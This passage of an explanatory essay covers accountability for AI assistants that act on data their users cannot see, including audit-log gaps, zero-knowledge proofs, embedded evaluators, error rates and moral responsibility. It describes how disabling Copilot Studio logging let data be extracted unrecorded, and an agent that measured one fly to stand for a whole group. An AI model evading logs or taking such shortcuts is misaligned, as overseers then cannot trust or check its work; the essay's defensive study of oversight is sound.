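Shared accounts cause a different failure, in which the log records that a file was read but not who made the request. Suppose 300 employees use the assistant through one service account. The file store records that the account opened C-117 at 10:42:07. If the assistant was handling a dozen requests at that moment, an investigator cannot tell from the time alone which one led to the read. The investigator might have to question twelve people, and Alice could not help because she does not know that the file exists.

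A log can also attribute too much to the user. If the assistant impersonates Alice while it searches the project notes, the log may show her opening 400 files in a minute, as if she were copying documents before leaving her job. A delegation token that names both Alice and the assistant avoids both errors if the file store records both names. When one agent hands part of a job to another, it must also pass on the request number, or the trail will end at the first agent.

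Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, logs a conversation only if the user has signed in. If an anonymous visitor extracts data from an agent, there is therefore no record of the interaction.

A company may not know which AI agents it has. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 82 per cent of organisations had unknown AI agents in their systems. According to Business Wire, the survey drew 418 responses, and the security firm Token Security paid for it and helped write the questions.

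### How many organisations can audit their agents

In October 2026 the security company Illumio published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of them said their organisations had let AI take over decisions and actions that "would have required human approval a year ago". Although 84 per cent said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

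These figures imply that at least 35 per cent of respondents claimed visibility but could not audit every action (84 − 49), and that at least 21 per cent had handed decisions to AI and could not audit every action (70 + 51 − 100).

The 70 per cent figure means that these organisations have dropped human approval for some, possibly minor, decisions, not that their agents generally act without sign-off. "Every action" is also a demanding standard, since a company that misses one action in a thousand would have to answer no. But respondents can only report what they believe, and in early July 2025 a Copilot customer might have honestly but mistakenly claimed to have a complete log.

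Illumio sells software that limits what one system can reach inside a network, so it benefits if companies worry about this. Surveys with other sponsors had similar results, though they asked different questions. In a survey by SailPoint, which sells identity-management software, nearly half of 353 IT professionals did not fully know what their agents were accessing (TechRadar, *Love and hate*). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own.

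In Illumio's survey, 24 per cent of respondents said that in the past year AI had accessed data it should not have reached (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Organisations with poor logs would miss some of these cases, so the true share could well be higher.

### A log that contains the secret

A log that keeps everything the model read will contain a copy of the complaint. Anyone who can open the log, including the company's IT department, can then read the complaint, even if the original file's access-control list excludes them.

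The text of prompts and responses is usually kept apart from the record of access. Copilot's audit record lists prompts and responses only by identification number. Compliance managers can read the text in a separate tool, and Microsoft lets organisations choose not to retain it. The separation is not always complete. Office 365 for IT Pros found full responses in compliance records in the user's mailbox, in an encoding that anyone with access to the records can easily reverse.

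A file's name alone can reveal a secret. Copilot's record includes the name of each file, and an administrator who saw one called "Complaint against Ben" would learn most of what the company wanted to hide. The name might also spread the mix-up over which Ben is meant, because the administrator may know only one. A number such as C-117 is safer, but someone has to keep the list that matches numbers to files.

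Alice's company could divide access as follows:

- Alice and Ben can each get the request number, which lets them ask for a review.
- An internal auditor can see who asked, when, and the numbers of the records that the assistant read.
- The head of personnel can open C-117 and the stored copy of the advice.
- An outside reviewer can see all of this if the head of personnel is accused of the mistake.

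The log should also record each time someone reads it, because a curious auditor could learn a lot from a month of other people's questions.

How long to keep the log depends partly on how late a mistake might be discovered. Microsoft keeps its pay-as-you-go audit logs for other companies' AI applications for 180 days. If Alice's assistant were one of these applications, the entry for 3 March would be deleted at the end of August, but Ben might not learn until his annual review in November that he had lost the assignment.

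Keeping everything forever creates risks beyond leaks. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a log shows Copilot opening certain files for a user, an opponent in a lawsuit could demand those files as possibly relevant. That might expose the namesake's complaint in a dispute that has nothing to do with him. The company could delete the text sooner and keep the record numbers and hashes for longer, as long as the original files survive. Any minimum retention period set by law takes precedence.

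Someone who wants to hide a mistake may try to change the log. A common protection is to chain the entries together, so that each new hash depends on the one before:

hᵢ = Hash(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Replacing C-117 with another number in entry 500 changes that entry's hash and every later one. A person with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an ombudsman. The altered chain will then not match the hash that the ombudsman holds.

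A chain cannot show that an entry was never written. Copilot's incomplete records would have passed a chain check, because none of them was altered after the software created it. Someone can also switch logging off. Datadog found in August 2025 that Copilot Studio did not record four kinds of change to an agent: removing its sign-in requirement, turning off its conversation log, sharing it, and publishing a new version. A dishonest employee with editing rights could have opened an agent to the public, stopped it from recording conversations, and extracted its data anonymously from outside. Neither the changes nor the conversations would have appeared in the logs.

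Microsoft rated this flaw important as well and fixed it by early October. When Datadog Security Labs retested in November, the entries for sign-in and conversation logging were missing again. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells tools for monitoring such logs, but it published its steps so others can repeat the test.

Korman and Datadog both found gaps in the logs by doing something that should have been logged and then checking for the entry. Alice's company could run the same test every week with a dummy complaint about an invented employee. The company would need to vary the questions it asks Copilot, because Copilot failed to record the file only when its answer did not link to it.

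## Checking a decision without revealing the data

With a good audit log, the head of personnel could find the complaint, but Ben, who wants to know whether the company treated him properly, cannot read the log. A court or a parliamentary committee can be in the same position. These outsiders can ask for a mathematical proof about the secret data, rely on an inspector who is allowed to see more than they are, or look at how often the system is wrong.

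### Committing to a rule in advance

Suppose a benefits agency uses a program to compare disability claims with medical records, which its caseworkers are not allowed to open. The program flags some claims for investigation. The agency keeps the rule for flagging claims secret, because claimants who knew it could word their claims to avoid a flag. A claimant whose claim is flagged may suspect that the agency invented a rule for her, or changed the rule after she complained.

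A commitment answers that suspicion. The agency combines the rule f with a long random number r and publishes only the hash of the two:

c = Hash(f, r)

The random number r stops anyone from guessing the rule f from the published hash c. The agency also cannot produce a different rule later that matches c, because no computer could find one in a reasonable time. If a court obtains f and r two years later, it can hash them and compare the result with c to confirm that the agency had this rule when it published c.

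Until the committed rule is revealed, the claimant has only a meaningless string of characters. A zero-knowledge proof shows her that a statement about the rule is true without revealing anything else about it.

### Proving a statement without giving away the secret

A colouring puzzle shows how this is possible. Suppose the agency claims to have coloured a network of points with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour, and it wants to convince a sceptic without showing him the colouring.

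1. The agency swaps the three colours around at random and sends the sceptic a separate commitment to the colour of each point.
2. The sceptic picks one link.
3. The agency opens the commitments for the two points at its ends, and the sceptic checks that the colours differ.
4. They repeat this many times, and the agency swaps the colours again before each round.

If the agency is lying, at least one link has two ends of the same colour. In a network with 20 links, the sceptic has at least a 1 in 20 chance of picking such a link in each round. The chance that he misses the lie in all 200 rounds is at most (19/20)²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000. If the agency is honest, the sceptic sees only two different colours in random order each round. He could have made up such pairs himself, so he learns nothing about the colouring from them.

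Any claim that a computer can check quickly once it has the secret can be turned into a puzzle of this kind. The network would be enormous for a real program, so practical systems use more compact encodings. One common type, the zkSNARK, produces a short proof that anyone can check later. A hash typically replaces the sceptic's random choices.

For each claim, the agency publishes a commitment to the medical record x, made with another random number s, and the result y. It then proves that it knows values of f, r, x and s for which

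c = Hash(f, r), d = Hash(x, s) and y = f(x)

The claimant sees only c, d, y and the proof. Because c is the same in every claimant's proof, she can check that the agency applied the same rule to her as to everyone else.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) helped bring this approach to automated decisions. Joshua Kroll's abstract for a talk, *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, describes audit logs that anyone can check for integrity. The logs give the public immediate assurance of "procedural regularity", for example, that all decisions followed the same policy, and preserve evidence for a later review. In another abstract, also called *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll observes that authorities review real decisions "only rarely, if at all".

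The proof covers only what happens after the agency commits. If a clerk had filed another patient's diagnosis in the claimant's record, the agency would commit to the wrong diagnosis and correctly prove that its rule led to a flag. The proof would also be valid if the rule were grossly unfair, for instance if it flagged everyone who had changed doctors twice. The agency could prove other properties of the rule, such as that it ignores postcodes, but somebody has to think to ask for them.

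### Surveillance orders under seal

In the US, federal courts approve some electronic surveillance in secret because a suspect who learned of an order could sabotage the investigation. One judge proposed a public cover sheet with a few facts about each case. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a more flexible system in which judges, law enforcement agencies and companies publish commitments to their surveillance actions and prove that these actions are consistent with each other.

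For example, a judge might commit to an order for 30 days of a suspect's emails, and the email company might commit to the data it handed over. The company could then prove that it handed over no more than the order allowed, without naming the suspect. The courts can adjust how much a proof reveals. It might disclose the 30-day period, or only that the order stayed within the legal maximum.

The system also computes totals using secure multi-party computation, the technique that lets the two millionaires compare their fortunes. Suppose three courts want to publish the total number of orders they approved, but none will disclose its own number. Each court splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to it, keeps one part, and sends one to each of the other two courts.

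| | Orders | Part for court A | Part for court B | Part for court C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court A | 12 | 40 | −65 | 37 |
| Court B | 30 | 11 | 52 | −33 |
| Court C | 7 | −20 | 9 | 18 |
| Sum | 49 | 31 | −4 | 22 |

Each court adds up the parts it holds and announces the sum. The three sums give 31 − 4 + 22 = 49, the correct total. The only parts court A has seen from the other courts are 11 and −20, and it cannot work out their numbers from these.

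Frankle and colleagues arranged this calculation in levels that mirror the court hierarchy and found that it ran efficiently at the scale of the whole federal judiciary. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, they were exploring a prototype with individual judges in 2018. An earlier paper, Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017), also covers cases in which the rules themselves are secret, and its design prevents officials from back-dating a record.

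None of this exposes surveillance that nobody recorded. The commitments help if only one party leaves an action out, because its records will not match those of the others. If the police and the company both left a wiretap without an order out of their records, there would be no record of it to compare.

### Proofs for large language models

A language model performs billions of calculations for every token, and until recently, proving them correct took far too much computation to be practical. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 figure of 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one processor core. Later that year, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presented a version of a DeepSeek model whose owner can prove that its answers were computed correctly without revealing its parameters.

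In November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, released FlashProve. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the system generates proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at 110 tokens per second on a single H100 graphics chip. That is about 16,500 times as fast as the 2025 figure, for a model 50 times as large, though the chip is also far more powerful than one processor core.

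Proving an answer still takes far more computing than producing it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, so an answer that costs a penny to produce would cost roughly 70 to 95 pence to prove. The agency might pay that for a decision to stop somebody's benefits, but probably not for every email an assistant drafts. Methods that need less computing give weaker guarantees. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes one that was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method of the time on a single pass through a 7-billion-parameter model.

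Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the system mainly as protection against model substitution. A provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it, so a routing service cannot secretly use a cheaper one. When the model can access data that the user cannot see, the user also needs to know that it received the right documents. A proof could also cover commitments to those documents, but it would not verify that their contents are accurate.

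### Inspectors who see more than the public

An inspector can read the documents and notice that something in them is wrong. AI companies have recently begun to let inspectors in, but to examine the companies' own models and safety practices, not decisions about individuals.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access like an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR evaluators have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators'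 conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI began letting outside groups test early versions of its models with GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire had agreed to work inside the company.

British courts have long had a similar arrangement in the special advocates who deal with secret evidence.

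| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Special advocate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May see | Internal tools and non-public information, much as an employee would | What the agreed scope covers | The secret evidence in the case |
| May tell others | Publishes its conclusions | Publish independently, though OpenAI may request a delay | Argues before the judge, but normally may not discuss the evidence with the client |
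| Decides what stays secret | Anthropic, for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI, for confidential information | The court, at the government's request |
| Can act on the findings | Anthropic, or a government that reads the report | OpenAI, or a government that reads the report | The judge who decides the case |

METR has already shown that a reviewer with access to a private report can find something important. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below 2 and calling a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Readers of the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks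 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's investigation of Anthropic shows how much an inspector may have to leave out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, about fifteen interviews, and internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence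 METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. After an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR found in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said so.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December 2026 that the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, 2026). White declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee can question Anthropic in public, but it has to rely on METR's judgement of evidence that the committee cannot read, much as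 Alice relies on the assistant.

Some critics doubt that METR deserves that reliance. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR disclosed the ties, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. The objection about authority is harder to answer while Anthropic grants access voluntarily.

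Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries instead that outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluator's opinion is a good one. The study of how people might lose control of AI is so new that companies make few standardised claims an auditor could verify, so an evaluator has to form an opinion. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Redaction does the most damage in such cases, because other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently. A complaint file is much easier to judge, since one competent reader could settle which Ben it concerns.

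Anthropic could publish a commitment to the unredacted report, as the benefits agency did with its rule. If a court ever obtained the full text, it could confirm that nobody had altered it since.

### Publishing the error rates

The benefits agency could also publish how often its program is wrong. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats the people who design and use such systems as agents of the public who may not serve its interests. These people can claim that secrecy prevents cheating or protects trade secrets when it hides bias or a lack of effort. Outsiders often cannot tell whether such a claim is true, but error rates give some evidence, and publishing them neither helps anyone cheat nor exposes a trade secret.

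Suppose the agency's program checks 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. It catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 495 (5 per cent) of the 9,900 honest claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15 per cent, are correct. The program is right about 9,495 of the 10,000 claims, so the agency could truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate, even though a program that never flagged anybody would be 99 per cent accurate.

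Whether this is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a rough first cut can make sense before a more careful review. If an official authorized to open the medical records checks every flag before anything happens to the claimant, the agency has narrowed 10,000 claims to 585 that need review. If a flag stops payments, 495 honest people lose their money, and the caseworkers who take their calls cannot see why.

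The agency doesn't know in advance which claims are fraudulent, so it has to estimate these numbers. One method is to have a doctor with access to the records thoroughly review a random sample. In a sample of 100 flagged claims, she would find about 15 correct flags on average, and usually between 8 and 22, which is precise enough to show that most flags are wrong. Missed fraud is harder to measure, because a random sample of 500 unflagged claims would have about a 58 per cent chance of containing none of the ten missed cases.

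A lopsided pattern of errors can be justified. Cofone and Strandburg cite the view that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to punish one innocent person. For food aid, they think it is almost certainly worse to turn away a family in need than to help one that does not qualify. They would require whoever runs the system to justify such an imbalance, and to disclose more if the explanation is unconvincing. (In their terms, an honest claimant with a flag is a "false negative", because they call a decision positive if it benefits the person. Most statisticians would call her a false positive.)

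Differences in error rates between groups are a stronger warning. Suppose 2,000 of the claimants have a long-term illness, and 20 of their claims are fraudulent. If 297 of the 495 wrong flags fall on this group, the program wrongly flags 15 per cent of the group's honest claims (297 of 1,980) and 2.5 per cent of everyone else's (198 of 7,920). It may be treating a long medical file as a sign of fraud. The overall figure of 5 per cent would have hidden this difference, but the public could ask about it without seeing anyone's records.

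Cofone and Strandburg note that designers may put too much effort into preventing the errors people notice and too little into preventing the rest. Alice's company would notice if the assistant recommended a consultant who then insulted a client, but it would probably never notice if the assistant passed over a good one. The company therefore has little incentive to prevent the second error unless somebody measures it.

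### What each check would have found about Ben

Ben would have learned nothing useful from a proof that the agreed model had read the committed documents and produced the advice. The proof would have been valid, because the model did read the complaint and advise against him.

The comparison of staff numbers that a program could run on the log would have been more useful as a proof. The company could not have proved that every personnel record behind the advice had the staff number of someone Alice was considering, so Ben would have learned that something was wrong without learning whose record it was. But someone would have had to foresee mix-ups over names and ask for this proof before the company used the assistant. The proof would also have failed if the complaint had no staff number, though that failure would at least have led someone to look.

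An inspector who could open the complaint would not have needed that foresight, but would have had to realise that the company employed two men with the same name. The head of personnel, who does not know Ben, might have missed this. The restriction on special advocates would seriously hinder them here, because an advocate who had read the file could not freely ask Ben whether he had ever worked in the other office.

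British law partly makes up for this. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), the House of Lords held that a terrorism suspect under a control order, which restricts a person's movements and contacts, must be told enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. In Ben's case, it might be enough to tell him, "The advice drew on a complaint from the other office." He could reply that he had never worked there. But his namesake would lose some privacy, because Ben could guess whom the complaint concerned.

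Measuring the assistant's error rate would probably not have identified Ben's case, but it might have exposed the fault behind it. Suppose the assistant used sealed files in 400 recommendations that year and confused two people in 20 of them. A reviewer who checked the files behind 40 random recommendations would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one mix-up, but only a 10 per cent chance of drawing Ben's. She would have to read the files because the results alone would not show the error.

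The company could use the sample to decide where to look more closely. After finding one mix-up, it could search the log for every recommendation that drew on a sealed file about someone who shares a candidate's name. That search would find Ben's case.

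## Who is responsible when the deciding fact was hidden

Suppose the company searches its log and finds Ben's case. Someone now owes him an explanation, and someone may deserve blame. They need not be the same person, since a manager can owe an explanation for a mistake that was nobody's fault.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition requires that the person acted freely enough, and the epistemic condition requires that she knew enough about what she was doing to be held responsible for it.

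Alice had control over the assignment, because she could have sent Ben to the client and nobody stopped her. But because the file was sealed, she did not know that the complaint existed, let alone that it concerned another man. The head of personnel could have known this but had no say in the assignment.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) states the conditions more formally. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she controlled her action, the action caused the outcome, and she believed she could have avoided responsibility for the outcome by acting differently. Whether Alice meets the last condition depends on which alternatives count. She had no reason to think she would avoid blame by sending Ben, but if she thought she would avoid it by calling the head of personnel, she meets the condition.

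### When ignorance is no excuse

As Rudy writes in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, ignorance usually excuses people unless they are to blame for it. Alice isn't to blame for leaving a sealed file unread. But she knew she was missing something, because the assistant had told her it could not give its reason. She then chose to rely on advice she knew she could not check.

Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, sets out two rival views of such choices. *Volitionism* holds that people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they ought to find out more. Alice is culpable if she thought "I should ask somebody about this" and didn't bother, but not if the thought never occurred to her. This is awkward because it favours managers who never think about such things. *Attributionism* holds that culpability depends on whether the ignorance came from a lack of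 moral concern. On this view, Alice is culpable if she did not care whether she was treating Ben fairly, but probably not if the company had assured her that someone else checked the restricted files.

Rudy thinks volitionism's idea of control is too narrow, and instead bases culpability on a person's capacities. Roughly, the question is whether Alice's abilities and opportunities were enough for her to notice the problem. She knew Ben, and may have found it odd that the files held anything against him. If she could easily have called the head of personnel, she bears some blame even if she never thought of it.

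She could not have avoided blame just by rejecting the advice, because it might have been a true warning. Her only responsible option was to refer the question to someone who could open the file. If the company gave her no way to do that, she deserves little blame.

### The responsibility gap

Perhaps nobody meets both conditions. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that this will become common with machines that learn. The operator of an ordinary machine knows from the manual what it will do, so she controls it and accepts responsibility by using it as specified. If it does something else, responsibility passes to the manufacturer. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

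A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records which kinds of terrain were easy to cross and steers by what it has learned. The rover drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command to do so. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gained on Mars. Matthias defines the responsibility gap as the class of cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. He thinks society must either accept the gap or give up learning machines, and he considers giving them up unrealistic.

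Ben's case has a different cause. The assistant may have worked exactly as its maker specified, and it need not have learned anything while in use. Alice lacked one fact because of an access rule that the company could change at any time. Matthias considers having an expert verify the output of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, but rejects the idea because the machine is meant for places that have no expert. Alice's company does have somebody who can open the file, so his objection is weaker in her case than it would be for data that nobody can open.

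Some critics deny that there is a gap because they think people are always responsible for what they do with technology. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) looks for a basis for this view in the fact that AI systems, unlike people, have to be started by a person. That identifies someone who acted, but Alice started the assistant's search without knowing about the complaint. The paper also lists proposals for closing the gap, including legal personhood for AI and vicarious responsibility, under which one party answers for what another does, as employers often do for their staff. It finds no consensus on the moral question. Vicarious responsibility would suit Ben fairly well, because the company could answer to him without anyone first having to prove that an employee was at fault.

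Gaps in responsibility can also arise without any machine. Suppose three managers will hire a candidate only if she is both skilled and reliable, and they vote on each quality separately. Two think she is skilled and two think she is reliable, so they hire her, although only one manager thinks she is both. If she does badly in the job, it is hard to say whose decision it was. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a result by Braham and van Hees that a procedure of this kind can avoid both gaps and fragmented responsibility only if it is a dictatorship, in which one person determines the outcome.

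Alice's company faces a similar difficulty, although the theorem does not cover it because the people involved make different decisions and do not vote. One person gave the assistant access to the file, another told it to keep quiet, and Alice chose Carla. Nobody decided that another man's complaint should rule Ben out. The company could give the whole decision to someone who is allowed to read the file, but then every sensitive assignment would have to go through that person.

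### Blaming the nearest person

When responsibility is unclear, organisations under pressure may blame whoever was closest to the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. That person takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, while the system and its designers escape blame. Alice is especially vulnerable to this because the log shows that she accepted the advice at 10:49. If the company only reprimands her, the next manager will face the same mix-up.

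In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) examine what a person would need to prevent such failures. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks, and interviewed people who build and use agents. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its figures fell within the permitted margin, so someone checking only the output would have accepted them. When the scientists reviewed its steps, they found that it had measured one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the average.

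The lead researcher also described an error that is closer to Ben's case. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs and the graph looks plausible, but each label is attached to the wrong moment of the fly's movement. In Ben's case, the complaint may be accurate and the assistant may have summarized it without error, but the complaint belongs to a different man.

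Passi and Singh conclude that oversight has four components: knowing what the system can and cannot do, observing its work, controlling it, and intervening in time, which depends on the other three. Observing the system's work includes seeing the information it retrieved, and Alice could not see the part that mattered. Even when nothing is hidden, observing an agent's work can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

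Their recommendations to deployers would make the overseer's job a real one:

- Give overseers the time, training and staff for the work, and count it as part of their job.
- Choose overseers who know the field well enough to judge whether the agent used an acceptable method.
- Decide in advance who may stop the agent, withdraw its credentials, demand a rerun or contest an output before anyone relies on it.
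- Make access to incident logs and independent assessment a condition of adopting the system.

They also ask developers to let users click on part of an answer and see the steps behind it.

The fieldwork shows convincingly how an error can go unnoticed when someone checks the output, but it does not measure how many more errors overseers would catch with these resources. The laboratory's scientists could also inspect the data behind the tasks, whereas Alice could not open the complaint. More time and training would not have changed that, and neither would clicking on the advice. The right to contest an output would have helped her most, provided her challenge went to the head of personnel.

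### What each party can answer for

A fair division starts from what each party could see and change.

| Party | Could see | Could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User (Alice) | The advice, the refusal to explain it, and what she knew of Ben | The assignment, and whether to ask anyone else |
| Overseer (Alice, or a separate approver) | The advice and whatever evidence the company provides | Whether the advice takes effect |
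| Data owner (head of personnel) | The complaint and its access-control list, but not Alice's question | Who may read the file, and how clearly it identifies its subject |
| Deployer (the company) | The permissions, the instructions, the log and the staff directory | All of these, and the procedure for review |
| Provider (the software firm) | Its own software and test results, but not the company's files | Default settings, safeguards, warnings and terms of sale |

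As the *user*, Alice can answer for relying on unexplained advice and for what she told Ben, but not for whether the complaint was about him. If she hid the assistant's role and told him she had simply preferred Carla, she would be at fault for that, however little she knew about the file.

If a separate *overseer*, such as a staffing director, had approved the advice, she could answer for how well she checked it and for disclosing what she could not check. If she knows that she cannot open one of the twenty records and signs without saying so, she falsely implies that somebody checked everything. That is worse than Alice's mistake, because others rely on the signature.

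The *data owner* is responsible for the accuracy of the complaint and for who may read it. If the head of personnel left out the namesake's staff number, she made the mix-up more likely. If she let the assistant read complaints for disciplinary work and the company then used them for staffing without telling her, she is not responsible for that use.

The *deployer* bears the most responsibility. The company gave the assistant access to the file, told it to withhold its reasons and made Alice the approver without giving her a way to refer doubtful cases. It cannot claim, as Matthias's rover programmer could, that the error was unforeseeable, because a mix-up between two employees with the same name is easy to foresee, and its own directory lists them both. Holding only the company responsible can leave no individual accountable, so a named manager should answer for the decision to use the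 assistant this way with these permissions.

The *provider* could not have known about either Ben. It can be held responsible for software that matches people by name when staff numbers are available, and for failing to warn customers about it. Similarly, Matthias says the maker of lifts that learn may not be responsible for one unpredictable delay but could be responsible for selling the lifts without explaining the risk.

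The Blog of the APA (2023), run by the American Philosophical Association, notes how hard it is to show that a particular party is responsible for an automated decision, or to divide the blame by percentages. In Ben's case, moral responsibility doesn't need to be divided into percentages. Alice can be fully responsible for failing to ask while the company is fully responsible for giving her nobody to ask. Compensation does have to add up to a fixed sum, but how to divide it is a legal question.

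### A provider that could not see

A far graver case shows how little a provider may know. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US forces were using the software company Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's model Claude. According to Scientific American, Anthropic had made Claude available in late 2024 on a Palantir platform for data classified up to "secret".

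In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a Bloomberg interview that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said that Anthropic's principle is that a human makes the final decision, and that he thought the military had followed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he could not know whether the military had followed the principle without knowing how the models were used. He may have inferred it from the military's own rules, under which commanders decide what to strike. But a rule is weak evidence of what happened on a particular day, and it does not show whether the commander had the time or the facts to judge the target. Amnesty International USA accused him of shifting the blame to an unnamed human.

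In April, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon deployed its models, the company could neither see how they were used nor shut them down, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports. This helped its case because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic wanted to show that it could not manipulate Claude inside classified networks, according to WJXT's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). A military customer has good reason to want a supplier that cannot interfere, but the same lack of access prevents the supplier from finding out whether its product contributed to a disaster.

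Reports conflict on Claude's role. The Next Web says that Maven used Claude and other tools to generate and rank targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts and thought the site had probably been on a list compiled over decades. Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike, because even an internet search would have revealed the school.

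Other reports describe human failures. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the Los Angeles Times, says an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed but recorded it in a tool that had no link to the official target database. A CNN report carried by the television station KEYT says senior commanders bypassed warnings that their target intelligence was badly out of date. Two sources attributed this to "expediency". On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings, and that press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. No public evidence establishes that Claude helped select the school.

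If CNN's account is right, the commanders would be culpable even under volitionism. They had a warning that they needed to know more, and, unlike Alice, they could have ordered a check. The agency that ran the database would be accountable for a note that never reached the people who needed it.

Anthropic can be held responsible for supplying Claude for use in a system it knew it could not check, but not for what happened inside that system. A provider's best chance to demand reports on serious incidents is before it signs a contract, but a powerful customer may refuse. According to WJXT, the Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract in a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Even if a customer accepts limits on use, the provider cannot tell from outside whether the customer follows them.

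### Whether a machine needs something to lose

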